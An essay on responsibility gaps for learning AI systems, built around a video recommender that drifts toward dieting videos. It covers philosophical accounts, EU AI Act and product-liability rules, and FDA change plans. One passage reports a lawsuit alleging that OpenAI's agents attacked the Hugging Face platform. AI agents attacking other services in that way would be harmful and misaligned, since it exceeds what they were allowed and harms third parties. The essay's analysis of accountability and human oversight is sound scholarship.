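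The argument is weakest at the step from unpredictable behavior to a lack of responsibility. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer can make statistical predictions, such as that 97% of elevators will run within 1% of their best performance, but considers them useless for assigning responsibility because they don't rule out errors. Yet we often hold people responsible for risks they knew only as probabilities, as when someone drives drunk. If trial and error makes mistakes unavoidable, the manufacturer can foresee that there will be some and can decide where the machine may experiment. The video service could have predicted that training on clicks would favor whatever attracts clicks, even though it could not have predicted what this teenager would see in June.

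### Four kinds of responsibility

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses of the word, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome.
- Role responsibility means having tasks or duties that come with a position.
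- Legal liability means being subject to punishment or having to pay compensation.
- Moral responsibility requires being a cause, having been able to act otherwise, and having been able to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires falling short of a moral duty or standard of care.

They suggest using the NESS test for causation, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Suppose 10,000 clicks pushed the recommender toward dieting videos, and any 6,000 would have been enough. Each click belongs to some group of exactly 6,000 that would be too small without it, so every click is a cause. Under this test, thousands of teenagers are therefore causally responsible, though few of them could have known that their clicks would affect what others saw.

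| | Causal | Role | Moral | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who clicked | Yes | No duty to manage the system | No, if they could not foresee the effect | Unlikely |
| Engineers who chose to train on clicks | Yes | Building and testing it | If they could have foreseen and prevented the drift | Possible, though the employer may have to pay |
| The company | Yes | Keeping the service safe | On the same conditions | If it broke a duty, or without fault under product liability |
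| The recommender | Yes | Tasks only | No | No |

Porter and colleagues warn that the person closest to the harm often gets too much of the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but engineering failures were also well documented, and only the driver faced criminal liability. At the video service, the equivalent might be a moderator who reviews reported videos. Porter and colleagues say that a duty must be achievable with the support available, and a moderator who sees one video at a time cannot detect a 2% change in the odds. A duty should also not conflict with a person's other tasks, which is a problem for an engineer whose job is to increase clicks.

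### More than one gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias identified only one of several problems. The paper calls this one the culpability gap, in which everyone who contributed to a harm has a legitimate excuse. Large bureaucracies and corporations had this problem long before machines could learn, because many people each contribute a little. Learning systems make it worse because they are harder to predict and explain.

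They add three other gaps, all of which could arise with the recommender. There is a moral accountability gap if nobody at the company can explain to the parents why their child saw these videos. There is a public accountability gap if a public broadcaster cannot explain the recommendations to citizens because it bought the recommender from a firm that kept its workings secret. There is an active responsibility gap if the engineers never thought it was their job to look for harmful drift, or had no time to.

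A remedy for one of these gaps can leave the others open. A compensation fund would help the teenager's family but would not explain what happened, and a rich company might treat the payments as a cost of business. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the expectation that new liability rules will solve the whole problem. They propose designing systems for meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The system, including the people who run it, must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the safety of young users. And for each relevant action, at least one person must understand what the system can and cannot do and know that they may have to answer for that action.

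The video service could meet the second condition by giving one manager the job of comparing the recommender with its launch version every month, and the power to stop the training. This also answers part of Matthias's argument, because a manager who knowingly releases an unpredictable system can be to blame for that decision even without being able to predict the particular harm. But if the company gives the manager the duty without the power, it is only choosing in advance who will take the blame for harm they couldn't stop.

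### Whether the gap matters

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that such gaps are a serious problem. Königs argues that a system's autonomy does not excuse people who were careless or meant to cause harm, so a gap could arise only where everyone took proper care. Developers therefore still have a reason to be careful, despite the common worry that responsibility gaps would remove it.

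In our case, blame depends on what the company did. If it never checked how its recommendations were changing, it was negligent and there is no responsibility gap. If it tested for drift, limited risky topics and still missed the problem, perhaps nobody is to blame. Königs adds that it might still be fair to make a blameless company pay for the damage.

This is a good answer to the fear that autonomy gives developers impunity, but it works only if we know what proper care is. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this objection to an earlier argument by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI accidents to the collapse of a carefully built bridge. Bridges have accepted standards of care, but standards for learning systems are still in dispute. An injured person must also prove that the company was careless, which is difficult without access to its records. Königs also sets aside harms to which many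 people contribute, but a recommender that learns from clicks involves both that problem and autonomy.

Others reject Königs's framing. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, argues that it makes no sense to accept that responsibility gaps exist and be indifferent to them. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. The video service fits that description quite well, since the executives who set the goal, the engineers who chose the training data and the managers who left the system unsupervised could all be partly responsible. It is then difficult to divide responsibility among them.

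### Tracing responsibility to human choices

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that every machine-learning system reflects human intentions, which we can trace through five layers. People choose an objective, select data and train the system, deploy it in a particular setting, use it, and supervise it afterward. At each layer, a person's responsibility depends on how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. This tracing would fail only if a system could replace its own objective with goals that did not derive from any human input, which Hilbert says no current system can do. Our recommender has changed a lot since January, but it still optimizes for clicks, the objective people gave it.

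Hilbert compares a language model to a die. The maker of a fair die does not choose any particular roll, but does choose the probabilities, and so has some responsibility for rare results that cause harm. A learning system is more like a die whose rolls change its later odds. With a fair die, the chance that the first five rolls all match is 1 in 1,296. A Pólya urn can start with one ball of each of six colors, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same color. The chance that the first five draws match is then 1 in 42, about 31 times as high. Nobody can predict which color will come up most often, but anyone who knows the rule can calculate how likely such a run is.

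This supports Hilbert against Matthias. Feedback makes the particular outcome harder to foresee but can make a general kind of outcome, such as a runaway topic, easier to foresee. California's suit against OpenAI also depends on foreseeability. The state alleges that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

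However, tracing a harm to human choices does not show how much each choice contributed. Almost everything a company does results from somebody's decision, so Hilbert's account has to rely mainly on foreseeability to assign responsibility. Hilbert accepts that courts will divide liability by a rule instead of measuring each party's exact contribution. US compensation for radiation exposure, for example, pays a claim if the exposure is at least as likely as not to have caused the illness.

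### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, specifically addresses learning loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale or after entering service. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops. This role responsibility exists before anyone suffers harm, so a regulator can enforce it without showing that the loop injured a particular person.

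The article sets no limit on how strong a loop may be. In the loop example, the service could remove the loop by no longer learning from viewing, or weaken it by learning mainly from videos that users searched for themselves. Either change could make its recommendations less useful, and the article does not specify how much usefulness the service must give up. The article also covers only "possibly biased" outputs, and a court might not consider a growing share of dieting videos to be bias.

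The rule would probably not apply to our recommender. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The act's list includes targeting job advertisements but not recommending entertainment.

Developers of high-risk systems do not have to comply yet either. The rule was due to take effect for most of them in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices that already fall under EU safety law.

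Systems on the market before those dates come under the rule only if their designs change significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change. It is unclear what counts as a design change in a system that keeps learning. If the code stays the same while the parameters change every night, the developer could argue that the design has not changed, even though the system behaves very differently.

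### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product, so it could apply to our recommender. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court must take into account the effect of the product's ability to keep learning.

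Under older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new directive removes this defense if the defect comes from software still under the manufacturer's control. The ability to supply updates counts as control, so a company that retrains its recommender every night cannot escape liability by showing that the system drifted after launch. The company also cannot reduce its liability by pointing to other people's contributions, such as the clicks of thousands of users, but it may owe less if the injured person was also at fault.

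The directive also makes causation easier to prove. A court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and if it doesn't, they must presume that the product is defective. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

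These rules assign the uncertainty about causation to one side instead of measuring what caused the harm. Suppose 100 teenagers with eating disorders sue the service, and its recommendations caused 60 of the cases, but nobody can identify all 60. If each teenager had to prove the cause and only 10 could, 50 victims would get nothing. If the court presumed causation in every case and the company could not rebut it, the company would also pay 40 people it did not harm. Either rule can settle the claims, but the engineers still wouldn't know which part of the loop to fix.

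A company may also respond to the risk of liability by stopping its system from learning, even where learning would make it safer. But the company is normally not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered given the state of science while the product was under its control, though member states can limit this defense. This defense would be hard to use for the recommender, since in 2013 researchers described a test for feedback in live prediction systems.

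The directive provides no remedy for some of the harms we have discussed. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The executive on the 34th floor lost only money, so the directive would not help. Our teenager's illness would count as damage, but the directive does not treat information as a product, so the company could argue that the videos caused the harm and the software merely delivered them.

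### Joint and several liability

Suppose one company supplied the learning algorithm and the video service deployed it, and both are liable for €100,000 in damage. The directive also adopts joint and several liability, so the family can demand the full amount from either company. The company that pays can then try to recover part of it from the other under national law.

This spares the family from working out how much each company contributed, but the two companies still have to divide the bill. Formal rules such as the Shapley value could set each company's share, but only if the companies agree on a causal model. If a court finds that the supplier should pay 80% and the supplier is bankrupt, the service has to pay all €100,000, although its own share was €20,000. The rule puts the risk of bankruptcy on the other company instead of the victim, and gives companies a reason to check their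 partners' finances and safety practices.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility theorem limits each agent's share of responsibility to what that agent could foresee, which leaves some responsibility unassigned. Strict liability and joint liability avoid this gap by allowing someone to owe more than they could have foreseen. Königs's distinction between blame and payment helps justify this, because a company can have a duty to compensate someone even if it did nothing blameworthy.

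When it is hard even to list the liable companies, a common fund can compensate the people harmed. Hilbert points to the US vaccine fund, which collects a tax on every dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. But careful and careless manufacturers pay the same tax, so without other rules, such a fund does little to encourage safety.

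### Approving changes in advance

Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change approved medical software in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

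According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its tumor-detection program on scans from new hospitals, and release each new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the tumors in a fixed test set. Under a similar provision of the AI Act, changes that a developer specified in advance do not require a new assessment of a high-risk system.

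A plan makes the manufacturer responsible for keeping changes within agreed limits, and it creates a record that investigators can compare with what the system did. It does not determine who caused an injury or who must pay for it. The system also learns more slowly and narrowly under a plan, because the manufacturer has to test each update and ask for permission again for any change the plan does not cover.

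What each update is compared with also matters. If a plan allowed each update to find up to half a percentage point fewer tumors than the version before it, twenty updates could lower the detection rate by 10 points without breaking the rule. The FDA does not regulate video recommenders, but our service would have the same problem if it tested each night's version only against the previous night's. A fixed limit of 3% on dieting videos would have stopped the drift after 57 nights, without anyone having to work out which clicks had caused it.
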